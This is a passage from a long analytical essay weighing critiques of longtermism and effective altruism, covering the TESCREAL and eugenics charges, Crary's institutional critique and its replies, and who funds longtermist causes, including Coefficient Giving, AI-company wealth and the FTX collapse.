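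Longtermists who hold the total view face a separate objection, because the view can favour saving some people over others. It counts a unit of wellbeing equally, whoever enjoys it, but a life that contains more wellbeing adds more to the total. If a posthuman could expect a thousand blissful years, saving her would do more good on this view than saving several ordinary people. If a disability really did lower a man's wellbeing, saving him would do less good than saving an otherwise similar man without it. Health economists face the same objection when they measure treatments by the years of healthy life that patients gain. The objection is serious, but it concerns adding up wellbeing and does not depend on any historical link to Galton or Huxley.

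Some people in the AI world openly rank humanity below its possible successors. Torres's later essay *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?* describes people who would welcome AI replacing humanity, much as *Homo sapiens* replaced *Homo erectus*. The charge fits them well, but it fits Ord less well because he hopes that humanity will be transformed and has spent much of his career trying to prevent its destruction.

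Torres also cites Singer, who wrote with a co-author in 1985 that "some infants with severe disabilities should be killed", partly, Torres says, because of the burden on society. Disability activists have protested this view for decades. But Singer reached it through his own utilitarian ethics, long before longtermism existed, and Torres reports that Singer now seems to think longtermism could be dangerous. His view is a problem for effective altruists who treat him as a founder, but it is little evidence about longtermists.

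*The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay by Ozy Brennan in the magazine Asterisk, turns the charge of harming disabled people against Torres. Brennan quotes Torres's call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation", along with demands to end economic growth and to stop trying to control nature. Brennan, who takes a daily pill for a disease that would otherwise make life unlivable, points out that ventilators and intensive care for premature babies are attempts to control nature, and that many disabled people would die without them. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated the demand, but taken literally, it would be disastrous for many disabled people. A person can want better ventilators and still reject the idea of a superior species, however, so this reply leaves the question of ranking open.

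### Free choice and coercion

Transhumanists usually answer the charge of eugenics by pointing to individual choice. *Playing to lose* (2021), a critic's article published by Oxford University Press, reports that they consider their plans "light-years removed" from the old state-run eugenics because each person would decide whether to enhance themselves or their future children. Philosophers call this newer view liberal eugenics. Bostrom has written that racism is "unacceptable", and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, most of which he wrote, condemned the coercion and racial assumptions of the earlier movement.

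The difference matters, because the state gravely wrongs a woman when it sterilises her against her will, and a couple who choose an embryo without a fatal disease do nothing comparable. But coercion was never essential to eugenics. American eugenicists held "better baby" contests, and First Things' *Eugenics, Voluntary and Otherwise* notes that they hoped people would do the right thing voluntarily, with the state stepping in if they didn't. Free choice therefore removes the worst feature of eugenics, but it doesn't show that transhumanism is entirely different.

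Torres replies that liberal eugenics would not stay liberal. In Torres's history, advocates of each new version of eugenics have promised better science and fewer prejudices than the last, and democracies kept sterilising people long after the Nazis had discredited the idea. Finland sterilised more than 55,000 people between 1951 and 1970, Sweden continued until 1975, and Japan did not repeal its law until 1996. But these were state programmes from the start, so although they show that eugenics can survive for decades in a democracy, they do not show that free choice by parents turns into compulsion.

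Savulescu, a defender of liberal enhancement, is a better example for Torres because the risk of extinction led him to give up on free choice in one case. He has defended parents' freedom to choose their children's genes, but he also argued, with the philosopher Ingmar Persson, that if scientists developed a safe way to make people more moral, its use should be compulsory. They feared that a few malicious people with advanced weapons could destroy humanity.

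Longtermist theory can create a similar pressure toward compulsion. A transhumanist who cares only about personal freedom can be content if most people decline to be enhanced. Bostrom's 2002 classification makes this outcome harder to accept, because it counts failure to reach posthumanity as an existential disaster, and many free refusals might lead to that. A longtermist who accepts the classification needs a firm principle against compulsion, for the same reason Häggström's president does. Someone who follows Ord's definition is under less pressure, and how much less depends on how much of humanity's potential they think would be lost if people stayed as they are.

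James Hughes and Eli Sennesh defend transhumanism from a left-wing position in their reply, "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". Hughes runs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which published Torres's article on existential risk in 2015, and Sennesh is a researcher at Vanderbilt University. In the 2025 Bungacast podcast episode *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, they discussed the acronym's faults, the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and what an alternative might look like. Hughes had already described one in *Citizen Cyborg* (2004), which argued that enhancement should be safe, open to everyone and under each person's own control. On this view, a billionaire buying an extra century of life is a problem because nobody else can afford it.

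Transhumanism has a left-wing history. In the 1920s two British scientists, J. D. Bernal, already a Marxist, and J. B. S. Haldane, who later became one, imagined artificial wombs and rebuilt human bodies, decades before the Extropians combined such hopes with support for free markets. This history is a good answer to the claim that transhumanism must serve the rich, but a weaker answer to the charge of eugenics because, as Torres notes, many progressives were eugenicists too. Equal access to enhancement would also not settle who decides what counts as an improvement. If every parent could choose a child's genes for free, and nearly all of them chose against deafness, there would soon be few deaf people left, even though nobody had been forced or priced out.

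### One creed or several?

Brennan agrees that the TESCREAL label can be useful. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects AI to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people will die if AI is delayed. But both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whose disagreements would make little sense to a medieval peasant who did not know what liberal democracy was.

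Brennan objects that Torres mistakes the shared premises of a conversation for a creed, as if anyone who accepts one of the ideas accepted them all. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning that they stop following an argument when its conclusions become too strange, and they stop at different points. Some worry about AI but reject the total view, and others work to prevent pandemics while giving a fifth of their salary for mosquito nets. Brennan adds that many people who work in AI have never heard of any of the seven movements. Brennan also suggests dropping cosmism from the acronym, whose letters could then spell REALEST, because cosmism is nearly the same as extropianism.

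Torres has defined "TESCREAList" in different ways. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig in June 2023, first defines a TESCREAList as someone who endorses most or all of the bundle, and later as anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres requires the more specific belief that we ought to create a posthuman species, and adds that Gebru may see it differently.

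Suppose an effective altruist gives to malaria charities, reads LessWrong every week and thinks that uploading minds to computers is absurd. She is a TESCREAList under the loosest definition, because she is linked to two of the movements, but not under the other two definitions. The newest definition is the most sensible, but it limits the critique. If people like her are outside the group, evidence about TESCREALists is no longer evidence about effective altruists in general. The same goes for a longtermist who wants to prevent pandemics and hopes that people will stay much as they are.

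Torres partly avoids this problem by arguing that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist, and that many don't say so because they take it for granted, just as few people announce that the Earth is round. This may be true of some of them. But if silence about transhumanism counts as evidence of belief in it, it is hard to see what could show that someone is not a transhumanist.

The definition works better for Yudkowsky and Andreessen than one might expect. Yudkowsky has long hoped for a posthuman future and wants a halt because he thinks a badly designed AI would ruin it. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) calls his book with Nate Soares a cover for a radical transhumanist agenda. Whether or not that accusation is fair, the two men's goals are part of the public record. But other people want AI stopped simply because it might kill them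 and their children. Torres also supports a moratorium, as Brennan notes, and is certainly not a transhumanist.

We can therefore infer from the label what someone hopes will happen in the distant future, but not what they want governments to do now. One camp wants the most powerful AI systems built as soon as possible, and the other wants to prevent anyone from building them. That disagreement isn't small for people alive today, although Torres regards it as a small variation on a shared vision.

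The grouping is most convincing as history. Yudkowsky and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, both active among the Extropians, founded the Singularity Summit with Peter Thiel, and the connection helped DeepMind get its first funding from Thiel. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, had worked for Goertzel. Torres challenges sceptics such as the philosopher Seth Lazar to explain the race to build superintelligence without mentioning all seven movements. A history of that race could hardly leave out the Extropians or the singularitarians, but it is less obvious that it would need to include the effective altruists who fund mosquito nets. Torres accepts that the profit motive also drives Google and Microsoft.

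Brennan also rejects the comparison with religion. Torres describes the bundle as a secular faith that atheists invented to replace heaven, but atheists have long looked for purpose in improving this world, and Brennan sees nothing sinister in that. Brennan argues that Torres also has a utopia, with lower birth rates, no growth and closer ties to nature, and that the real dispute is about which utopia to aim for. This goes too far, because Torres also objects to what people might do in the name of a perfect future, and that objection applies to any utopia, including Torres's own.

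### Scholarly responses in 2025 and 2026

Later scholars have tended to apply the TESCREAL paper's argument more than they have tested it. Jaiswal, a human rights consultant, praises the paper for combining several disciplines and accepts the link it draws between eugenics and leading figures in AI. Pérez-Urbina's study of AI executives, published the same year, explains their outlook without eugenics. It describes a "techno-supremacy doctrine", which holds that technology drives social change, that this change is progress, and that technical solutions are better than all others. Transhumanism is only one expression of this doctrine. An executive could believe all of it and have no interest in anyone's genes, so the doctrine explains the confidence of AI companies with fewer assumptions than the TESCREAL paper needs, although it does not explain the interest in IQ.

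Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, rely on the genealogy to argue that AI safety research rarely mentions race because the field's intellectual roots are in eugenics. They used language models to classify the abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten major conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share of papers on AI safety grew from 0.5 percent to 6.4 percent. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities.

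Their method produces part of the gap. The models had to put each paper into a single category, and the definition of AI ethics included discrimination while the definition of AI safety covered misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A paper mainly about racial bias would normally count as ethics, however much its authors cared about safety. Silva and Oduro also looked for race-focused papers in every category and found 254, only three of which described racial harm in safety terms. That is better evidence that papers rarely discuss the two subjects together, but it does not show why. Researchers may have divided up the work, as cancer specialists and heart specialists do. Supporting the explanation from eugenics would require evidence that safety researchers with ties to transhumanism neglect race more than those without them.

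## Whether longtermism leaves unjust institutions unexamined

The institutional critique is that effective altruists, and longtermists after them, relieve symptoms without questioning the institutions that cause them. A donor who buys mosquito nets, for example, protects some children for a few years but does nothing about the debts, trade rules or bad government that may explain why the children's country cannot buy its own nets. This critique does not depend on anyone's prejudices or on where longtermist ideas came from.

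The objection is older than effective altruism. Berkey (2017), in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism*, finds an early version in a 2002 article by the philosopher Paul Gomberg about private efforts to relieve hunger. Several critics raised it against effective altruists in 2015, and Crary later turned it into an argument about how longtermists think.

### From Srinivasan to Crary

In *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better*, for the London Review of Books. She observed that the word "oppression" appears in it once, and that MacAskill does not address debt, imperialism, war or the exploitation of labour. She wrote that effective altruists try to understand power only to align themselves with it. She also found the movement oddly individualistic, because each calculation concerns one person's choice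 and assumes that everyone else will carry on as before.

Srinivasan conceded, however, that effective altruists could in principle support an anti-capitalist revolution, since they are committed to whatever does the most good. Even earning to give could serve radical ends, as it did when Engels worked at a Manchester mill to support Marx.

Srinivasan doubted whether anyone could calculate the expected value of becoming a revolutionary. MacAskill had helped an Oxford student decide whether to go into politics. Ambitious students on the student's course had historically had a 1 in 30 chance of entering Parliament, and he put the expected value of her trying at £8 million. To do the same for a revolutionary, he would have to estimate the value and probability of a society unlike any that exists. Srinivasan argued that the further effective altruists go into politics, the more they have to rely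 on the same common sense as everybody else.

Crary's first essay on the subject, *Against ‘Effective Altruism’* (2021), takes its main example from animal charities. Animal Charity Evaluators, a group that applies effective altruist methods, gave its two highest ratings for 2019 to nine organisations. At least eight worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator said it was more confident in its estimates of the short-term effects of such reforms than in estimates of the long-term effects of efforts to change the whole system. Critics call this measurability bias, a preference for whatever is easiest to measure. Crary thinks it keeps funding from other groups, such as vegan organisations that work through churches and street markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States.

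The ratings show what one evaluator preferred in one year, but not that it chose badly. Crary grants that the reforms can lessen the pain of many animals and might even hasten the end of factory farming, but she fears that they will help it survive.

Leiter Reports' *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on a widely read philosophy blog, called the institutional critique the "really decisive one" among Crary's objections. But in a talk that Oxford Public Philosophy's *Letter to a Young Philosopher* reproduces, Crary herself had described it as the best known criticism of effective altruism but also the least threatening. Effective altruists accused of neglecting things that are hard to measure can promise to measure them better. Crary wanted an objection that they could not accommodate in this way.

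### Crary's argument about method

Across the 2021 essay, *The toxic ideology of longtermism* and her 2026 talk, her argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Longtermists judge outcomes from an abstract, impartial standpoint, which the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called the point of view of the universe.
2. People can recognise structural injustice only if they know its history and look at it from an engaged social perspective, one informed by the suffering of those it harms.
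3. Longtermists therefore cannot recognise structural injustice by their own method.
4. As a result, they favour remedies that fit existing markets and states.
5. That fit, and not the quality of their arguments, explains their success with the rich.

Impartiality and abstraction are different, and longtermists are more clearly committed to impartiality. Giving everyone's wellbeing equal weight does not require anyone to ignore history. A judge in a land dispute must be impartial between two families, but she would be a poor judge if she refused to hear how each of them came to live there. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, which discusses a 2023 volume of criticism that Crary edited with Carol Adams and Lori Gruen, similarly suggests that many effective altruists are trying to take the view from everywhere, not the view from nowhere.

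Crary has a better case about the measures they use. The quality-adjusted life year, a standard unit in health economics, counts a year in perfect health as one and a year of illness as a fraction of one. Suppose that two villages have the same rate of kidney disease, one because of a drought and the other because a mining company poisoned the river. Their losses are identical in these units. The measure doesn't record that one village was wronged, or that the company may soon poison another river.

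The villages also show that Crary is right about the importance of history. Her claim about social perspective is harder to assess, because people mean several things by it. In the 2023 volume, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima describe campaigns for meat substitutes that were unlikely to work in poor communities of colour in the United States or outside the cities in Brazil, because people there could not afford the products or find them in nearby shops. Local people could have told the campaigners this. The *Review* accepts this lesson but rejects the stronger suggestion that belonging to a community reduces the need for other evidence, because the causes of social problems are often unclear even to the people who suffer from them.

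Crary's own version draws on the postwar Oxford philosophers Iris Murdoch and Philippa Foot. On this view, some facts about value are objective, but only someone with the right sensitivity will notice them. For example, an observer with no idea of humiliation might watch a clerk make an old man beg for his pension and see only a delay. This is plausible, but longtermists can feel humiliation and recognise it in others. To reach her conclusion, Crary has to show that their theory stops them from using what they notice.

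Longtermism may leave unjust institutions unexamined in one important respect. Suppose that the heirs of the mining company have $1 million to give away. They owe it to the village, but it would save ten times as many lives somewhere else. An effective altruist could know the whole history and still advise them to send the money there. Crary follows Foot in treating benevolence as one moral aim among others, such as giving people what they are owed. On her view, if the heirs ought to pay the village, it is a mistake to add that doing so produced a morally worse result. The two sides can agree on every fact about the river, because their disagreement is about whether a debt is a different kind of reason from a benefit.

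Srinivasan thought effective altruists could include justice in their calculations, but the far future would then outweigh it, as in Beckstead's argument. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who defends effective altruism, suggests a more promising compromise in *Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023). People who put justice first could meet their special obligations and then do as much good as possible with what is left. This would protect the village as long as such obligations are limited, as Chappell assumes. Crary endorses the view that the wealth of the global North depends on treating nature, women's unpaid care and the work of marginalised people as free resources. If she is right, what donors owe might use up most of what they have.

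The claim about remedies fits effective altruism's earlier work better than it fits longtermism. A bias toward measurable results can help explain a preference for mosquito nets over land reform, but not a preference for AI safety, whose benefits are largely guesswork. A longtermist who supports AI safety can't dismiss a social movement for having effects that are too hard to measure. Crary suspects that Ord ranks AI above environmental damage because AI looks like a problem his existing tools can address. Ord's stated reason is that AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe, and Crary does not show that the convenience of the tools influenced his estimate.

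To explain effective altruism's success with the rich, Crary points out that its advocates use the language of economic efficiency and urge graduates to take highly paid jobs, and that Singer has called Bill Gates and Warren Buffett the greatest effective altruists in history. Billionaires would probably welcome this message. Chappell offers an equally unflattering explanation of the critics' views. He writes that wealthy academics have an incentive to prefer moral views that reward saying the right things over giving money away, and several contributors to the 2023 volume complain that effective altruist standards have made it harder for them to get funding. Both explanations may be partly true, but they don't help decide whether donors should pay for bed nets or land reform.

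### "Nothing in principle" and what it leaves out

Brian Berkey, who teaches business ethics at the Wharton School, gives the standard reply. He argues that no version of the institutional critique is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. Effective altruists should support political reform if it would do the most good, and he allows that in that case they may all have reason to spend most of their money and time on it. Critics who favor reform even when something else would do more good have to explain why anyone should prefer it.

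Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, compares his view to saying that a battlefield doctor should treat a wounded soldier instead of only protesting against the war. The comparison works against someone who thinks aid is pointless until the system changes, but less well against critics who think aid can prolong the problem, because treating a soldier's wound does not usually lengthen the war. The economist Angus Deaton, for instance, has argued that foreign aid can make governments less answerable to their own people.

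Chappell turns Berkey's reply into a dilemma. If the critics' total evidence supports the idea that systemic change is a better bet than the alternatives, effective altruist principles already recommend it. If it doesn't, the critics have no basis for recommending it. This evidence can come from history as well as from randomised trials. Someone who believes that the civil rights movement greatly improved American society can use its record as a reason to expect good results from similar campaigns.

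Crary answers that the method still hides which changes are needed. For example, a school might give free breakfasts to hungry pupils and show every year that their marks improve. If nobody asks why so many parents cannot afford food, nobody discovers that the town's main employer has been underpaying them. The school follows its evidence but never compares breakfasts with a campaign for better wages. The *Review* identifies a similar gap in expected value reasoning, which can only rank the options and futures that somebody has thought of. It recommends learning from liberation movements, whose members have thought hard about how else a society might work.

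The school could correct its mistake by asking the parents. Crary argues that effective altruists can't correct theirs, because social movements change the norms by which people judge a society, so an observer can't predict their results and add them up like ordinary effects. The history of the term "sexual harassment", which American feminists popularised in the 1970s, gives her some support. A forecaster in 1965 using the categories of the time would have left out much of the good that feminism was about to do, because few people had a name for the harm. Chappell could reply that we now know this about past movements and can allow for it in judging new ones. But a donor who made a general allowance for unexpected benefits would still not know which movement to apply it to.

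Singer defended effective altruism against Crary in a public debate in July 2024. *The Singer/Crary EA Debate* (Chappell, 2024), a strongly partisan account, reports Singer as saying that effective altruists look for many kinds of evidence and can support speculative "moonshots". Crary replied, in Chappell's account, that effective altruists either consider only randomised trials or have nothing distinctive to offer. The longtermists' own projects refute the first alternative. The second is stronger, since nearly everyone claims to follow the evidence. But earlier charity evaluators judged organisations by measures such as overhead costs, which reveal little about whether a programme helps anyone, so Singer could fairly say that looking at results was a change. And if effective altruism is just common sense about evidence, it is harder to call it a toxic ideology.

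Broi (2019), in *Effective altruism and systemic change*, offers a narrower criticism that avoids this stalemate. He advises critics to examine two working assumptions rather than the core principles: that each extra dollar given to a cause does less good than the one before, and that donors should start with the easiest gains. The first assumption is often false for political campaigns. Suppose a campaign needs $10 million to win a law that would save 10,000 lives, and achieves nothing with less. Ten donors with $1 million each could save 10,000 people by all funding the campaign, but only 2,500 by all buying bed nets at $4,000 per life saved. Yet a donor who expects the others to buy nets should buy nets too. This is a practical form of Srinivasan's complaint about treating other people's behaviour as fixed.

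Chappell denies that there is any bias. He expects that the large effective altruist funders would pay for such a campaign if they saw compelling evidence for it, and that smaller donors would organise to join in. He may well be right, but the quickest solution to the donors' problem is a single person rich enough to pay the whole $10 million, which is an awkward answer to critics who object to anyone being that rich.

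### Revolution as a long shot

The *Review* calls the case for longtermism analogous to the case for revolution, since longtermists and revolutionaries both ask people to give up a reliable benefit now for a small chance of an enormous one later. Longtermists can answer that revolutions sometimes make life much worse for the poorest, but a very long future might also be terrible.

Longtermist arithmetic makes political changes matter more, but it doesn't show which changes to make. A change that lowered the risk of extinction by one in 100 million would be worth a million lives, like Torres's second button, and one that raised it by as much would be as bad as losing a million. Nobody can estimate the effect of abolishing capitalism on that risk so precisely, or say confidently whether it would raise or lower it. Chappell thinks that people who are clueless about an action's consequences have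 little reason to take it, especially if they could save a life instead. That is a good reason to be cautious about revolution and about the more speculative longtermist projects.

Berkey notes that the comparison is also awkward for critics, many of whom favour unlikely political reforms over mosquito nets yet consider it misguided to spend money on unlikely threats to human survival. He sees no clear principle that would justify both preferences. Crary could supply one. On her view, people who resist an injustice are responding to what others are owed, and they can be right to do so even when they will probably lose, so her defence of political struggle doesn't depend on its expected benefits. A critic who accepts the effective altruists' standard and disputes only the estimates can't give this answer.

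Nathan Robinson, the editor of Current Affairs, is a critic of that kind. In *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, a 2023 conversation with Torres published in the magazine, he says he is a socialist because he is a "lowercase effective altruist". He argues that it would be much easier for the state to tax everyone on Wall Street than for one person to work there and give his salary away. This argument is about what does the most good, so it supports Berkey's claim that the disagreement is often about facts. It also suggests that effective altruists have missed an obvious option, although a donor who cannot raise taxes by himself still has to decide what to do with his salary.

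### What longtermists write about growth and capitalism

Torres says in the same conversation that effective altruists give almost no serious thought to colonialism or to how poverty originates in systems of power. Neither Torres nor Robinson surveys what effective altruists have written, and Robinson acknowledges that some people deny the charge. The two best-known longtermist books contain evidence for and against it.

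Near the end of *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill says he favours systemic change. To solve climate change, he writes, we need "companies like Shell to go out of business", which personal decisions about what to buy will not achieve. He then recommends donating to effective non-profits. *The toxic ideology of longtermism* calls his support for systemic change empty rhetoric. That is too harsh, because a donation can pay for lobbying or a legal campaign as easily as for bed nets. But driving oil companies out of business could leave the rest of the economy as it is, and Crary is right that this is far from the change in values and social structure she has in mind.

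The same book devotes much of a chapter to the abolition of slavery. MacAskill argues that abolition was not economically inevitable and might not have happened without a long moral campaign. Slavery was profitable and had powerful defenders, so he can hardly believe that good is always done within existing institutions. He also lists political activism among the most valuable things his readers can do. Crary objects to his description of longtermism as an extension of the ideals behind civil rights and women's suffrage, because members of those movements were already fighting for a better future. Her objection is fair, but it doesn't show that he ignores such movements.

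On economic growth, MacAskill is more conventional. He worries that if innovation stalls, humanity could be stuck for a long time with dangerous technologies and no defence against them. He does not think growth can go on for ever, and points out that present rates could not last even ten thousand years. His argument for avoiding stagnation would apply equally to socialist and capitalist economies. However, the usual measure of growth leaves out unpaid care and most damage to nature, neither of which Crary thinks rich countries pay for, so someone who relies on that measure could mistake shifting these burdens onto others for progress.

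MacAskill also favours experiments with new forms of society. He suggests founding cities with their own laws, and allows that some might be Marxist or anarchist. The *Review* similarly urges effective altruists to study the communes that radicals have already built. Such communities would provide only limited evidence about life under another system, because they would still trade with the capitalist economy around them.

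In *The Precipice*, Ord offers an institutional explanation of why the world neglects existential risk. He describes protection from extinction as a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they pay for it. Markets supply too little of such goods, and so do national governments, because most of the benefit goes to foreigners and to people not yet born, who cannot vote. He complains that the body overseeing the international ban on biological weapons had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. His remedies include stronger international institutions.

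Longtermists do examine institutions, but mainly for failing to protect the future. Ord's account explains why nobody pays for enough protection. It is not designed to explain why one group is poor and another rich, or how the rich group stays rich, so an economist could accept all of it without asking who owns what.

The practical record is also mixed. Effective altruists have worked on criminal justice in the United States, immigration reform and factory farming laws, all of which involve institutions, but most of this work comes from the movement's concern with present suffering, not from longtermism. Closer to longtermism, MacAskill and the philosopher Tyler John have proposed citizens' assemblies to advise governments on behalf of future generations. Torres, however, points out that leading effective altruists have defended buying goods from sweatshops because the other jobs available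 to the workers are worse. This defence may be correct as advice to a shopper, but it takes the other jobs as given, whereas a trade union would first ask why they are so bad.

### An objection to longtermism or to all philanthropy?

In 2026 Crary applied her argument against longtermism to consequentialism in general, the view that acts are right if they have the best results, and to "impact investing", in which investors seek a social benefit along with a profit. Singer had suggested in 2021 that helping people to escape poverty and get an education is among the best things we can do, whether or not humanity is at a turning point. That would keep the concern for the future but drop the emphasis on extinction. Crary rejects this approach too, because Singer would still judge actions by the same abstract method, so her objection gives no reason to prefer funding mosquito nets to funding AI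 safety.

The history of utilitarianism is evidence against the strongest form of the claim. The utilitarian John Stuart Mill compared the legal position of wives to slavery and asked Parliament in 1867 to give women the vote. His theory did not stop him from recognising an injustice built into law and custom that most of his colleagues could not see. But Mill also worked for the East India Company for 35 years and thought despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it improved them. Although he recognised the subjection of English women, he misjudged that of Indians, whom he knew mostly from documents in a London office. Crary could reasonably cite this as an example of how distance distorts moral judgement, but that conclusion is weaker than hers, because Mill held both views while using the same method.

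The complaint that philanthropists leave the sources of their wealth alone applies equally to people who endow opera houses. Chappell sees no inconsistency in trying to make the economic system more equal while encouraging people who are already rich to give their money away well. The two aims are logically compatible, but attention and talent are limited in practice, and Crary is concerned that effective altruists attract idealistic students who might otherwise have joined a movement for social change. She doesn't provide evidence about whether they would have done so.

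Longtermism adds its own reason to give some injustices low priority. A consequentialist who cares mainly about the present has a strong reason to oppose a caste system that ruins millions of lives. For a strong longtermist, those lives are a tiny part of the total, and the caste system matters chiefly if it might last for thousands of years or affect humanity's chances of survival. An injustice that will probably fade within two centuries is a low priority for him, however cruel it is, and he has much more reason to worry about a dictatorship that could use technology to stay in power forever.

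A related difficulty for reformers is that changing global institutions takes decades, especially when the people who profit from them resist. Without bed nets, many of the people the nets would save this year will die before any reform arrives. Berkey points out that someone who funds reform instead of nets is therefore asking today's poor to go without help so that different people can live under fairer institutions later. That may be justified, but not, he argues, on the grounds that respect for today's poor requires it.

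## Who pays for longtermism, and what the money does

Crary explains longtermism's success by its appeal to the rich, so her case depends partly on who the donors are and what they have funded. Most of the money has come from a few people who made fortunes in technology. The largest donors have also given heavily to causes that have little to do with the far future, such as fighting malaria and factory farming.

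### The donors and their gifts

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former journalist, have given the most. In The Independent's *Billionaire Cari Tuna on why the organization she started will offer free advice*, Tuna recalls that people often advised her to follow her passions, but she worried that if every major donor did so, philanthropy would miss some of the best chances to help the most disadvantaged people. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Open Philanthropy, which they helped to found, finds the grants and has funded work on AI safety since 2015.

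Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The organization said in its announcement that it had helped Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give away more than $4 billion, and that global health had received more than any other cause (Coefficient Giving, 2025). A year later, the Associated Press reported that the organization had directed more than $8 billion since 2014, including other donors' money.

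Coefficient Giving's spending has grown quickly. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the sums for catastrophic risks. Its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) give the sums for health and animals.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security, including training people for the field | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
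| Biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
| Global health and farm animals | over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, plus other grants |

In 2025, catastrophic risks received about as much as global health and farm animals together. In 2024, AI and biosecurity received a combined total of only $198 million. The $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations is a surge that Coefficient does not expect to repeat every year.

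Some AI safety funding does not depend on longtermism. Coefficient's managers justify the increase in this funding mainly by saying that AI may transform the world within a few years. Someone who cares only about people now alive could accept that reason.

The other well-known donors have given less, or less regularly. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and has given tens of millions of dollars, mostly for work on AI. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave Shiba Inu coins to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons. The institute valued the coins at about $665 million. Elon Musk had given it $10 million in 2015, of which about $1.5 million reached Bostrom's institute in Oxford. By 2013 Peter Thiel had given well over $1 million to Yudkowsky's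 Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

Musk has drifted away from the longtermist movement and Thiel has turned against it, though critics still list both among its patrons. Musk now runs his own AI company, and most of the money his $16 billion foundation gave in 2025 went to another of his nonprofits. In 2025 lectures, Thiel argued that the Antichrist might take power by promising to protect people from existential risks, and he named Yudkowsky as an example of such a figure.

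### Fortunes made from AI

The next large donors may be people who became rich by building AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders say they will give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report. The reason Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave in January was his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026), which has nothing to do with the far future.

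The pledge may yield less than the stated figure, because the founders can withdraw it and its value depends on the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Within a week of the sale, the shares had fallen below their initial price, according to *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish report from Dagens PS.

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also promised 5 percent of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and ruled out using those shares for lobbying or political giving. TechCrunch estimated that the fund could be worth about $80 billion, employees' pledged donations $23 billion and the company's matching gifts $53 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. OpenAI staff were able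 to donate shares in November 2025, 18 months later than expected, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025).

It is unclear how much of this money will reach longtermist causes. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that organisations linked to effective altruism and AI safety would receive much of it. More than 60 current and former Anthropic employees have pledged at least a tenth of their income through Giving What We Can, but the company employs 5,300 people. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Amodei and his sister and co-founder, Daniela, have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Early commitments include three that are not longtermist: $200 million from the company to study and address AI's effects on workers, $50 million for the city of San Francisco,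 and a founder's planned gift to a savings programme for American children.

Even so, charities are already spending in anticipation. GiveWell made $418 million in grants in 2025 and expects to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Coefficient increased its contribution because it expects much more money from other donors later, but it warns that this money depends on "some extremely volatile assets" and may never arrive. If AI shares fall sharply, funding for mosquito nets may fall along with funding for AI safety research.

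### Earning to give and the collapse of FTX

Effective altruists have counted on a volatile fortune before. In the summer of 2021, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had pledged $46 billion to the movement's causes. In May 2022, MacAskill put the figure at $30 billion. Much of this money was Sam Bankman-Fried's paper wealth.

Bankman-Fried was earning to give. To see the argument for this, suppose a graduate takes a finance job that pays $200,000 a year, and she gives away half her pay. If saving a life with mosquito nets costs $4,000, her $100,000 saves 25 people a year. She might have saved fewer as a doctor in a rich country, because if she hadn't gone to medical school, someone else would have taken her place. The argument works only if the finance job does little harm, or if she does no more harm in it than the next applicant would have done.

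MacAskill suggested earning to give to Bankman-Fried in 2012, when Bankman-Fried was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Bankman-Fried went to work for a trading firm, gave away much of his salary, and later founded the trading company Alameda Research and the FTX exchange. By 2015, when Bankman-Fried had already chosen his career, MacAskill was saying that only a small proportion of people should earn to give for the long term.

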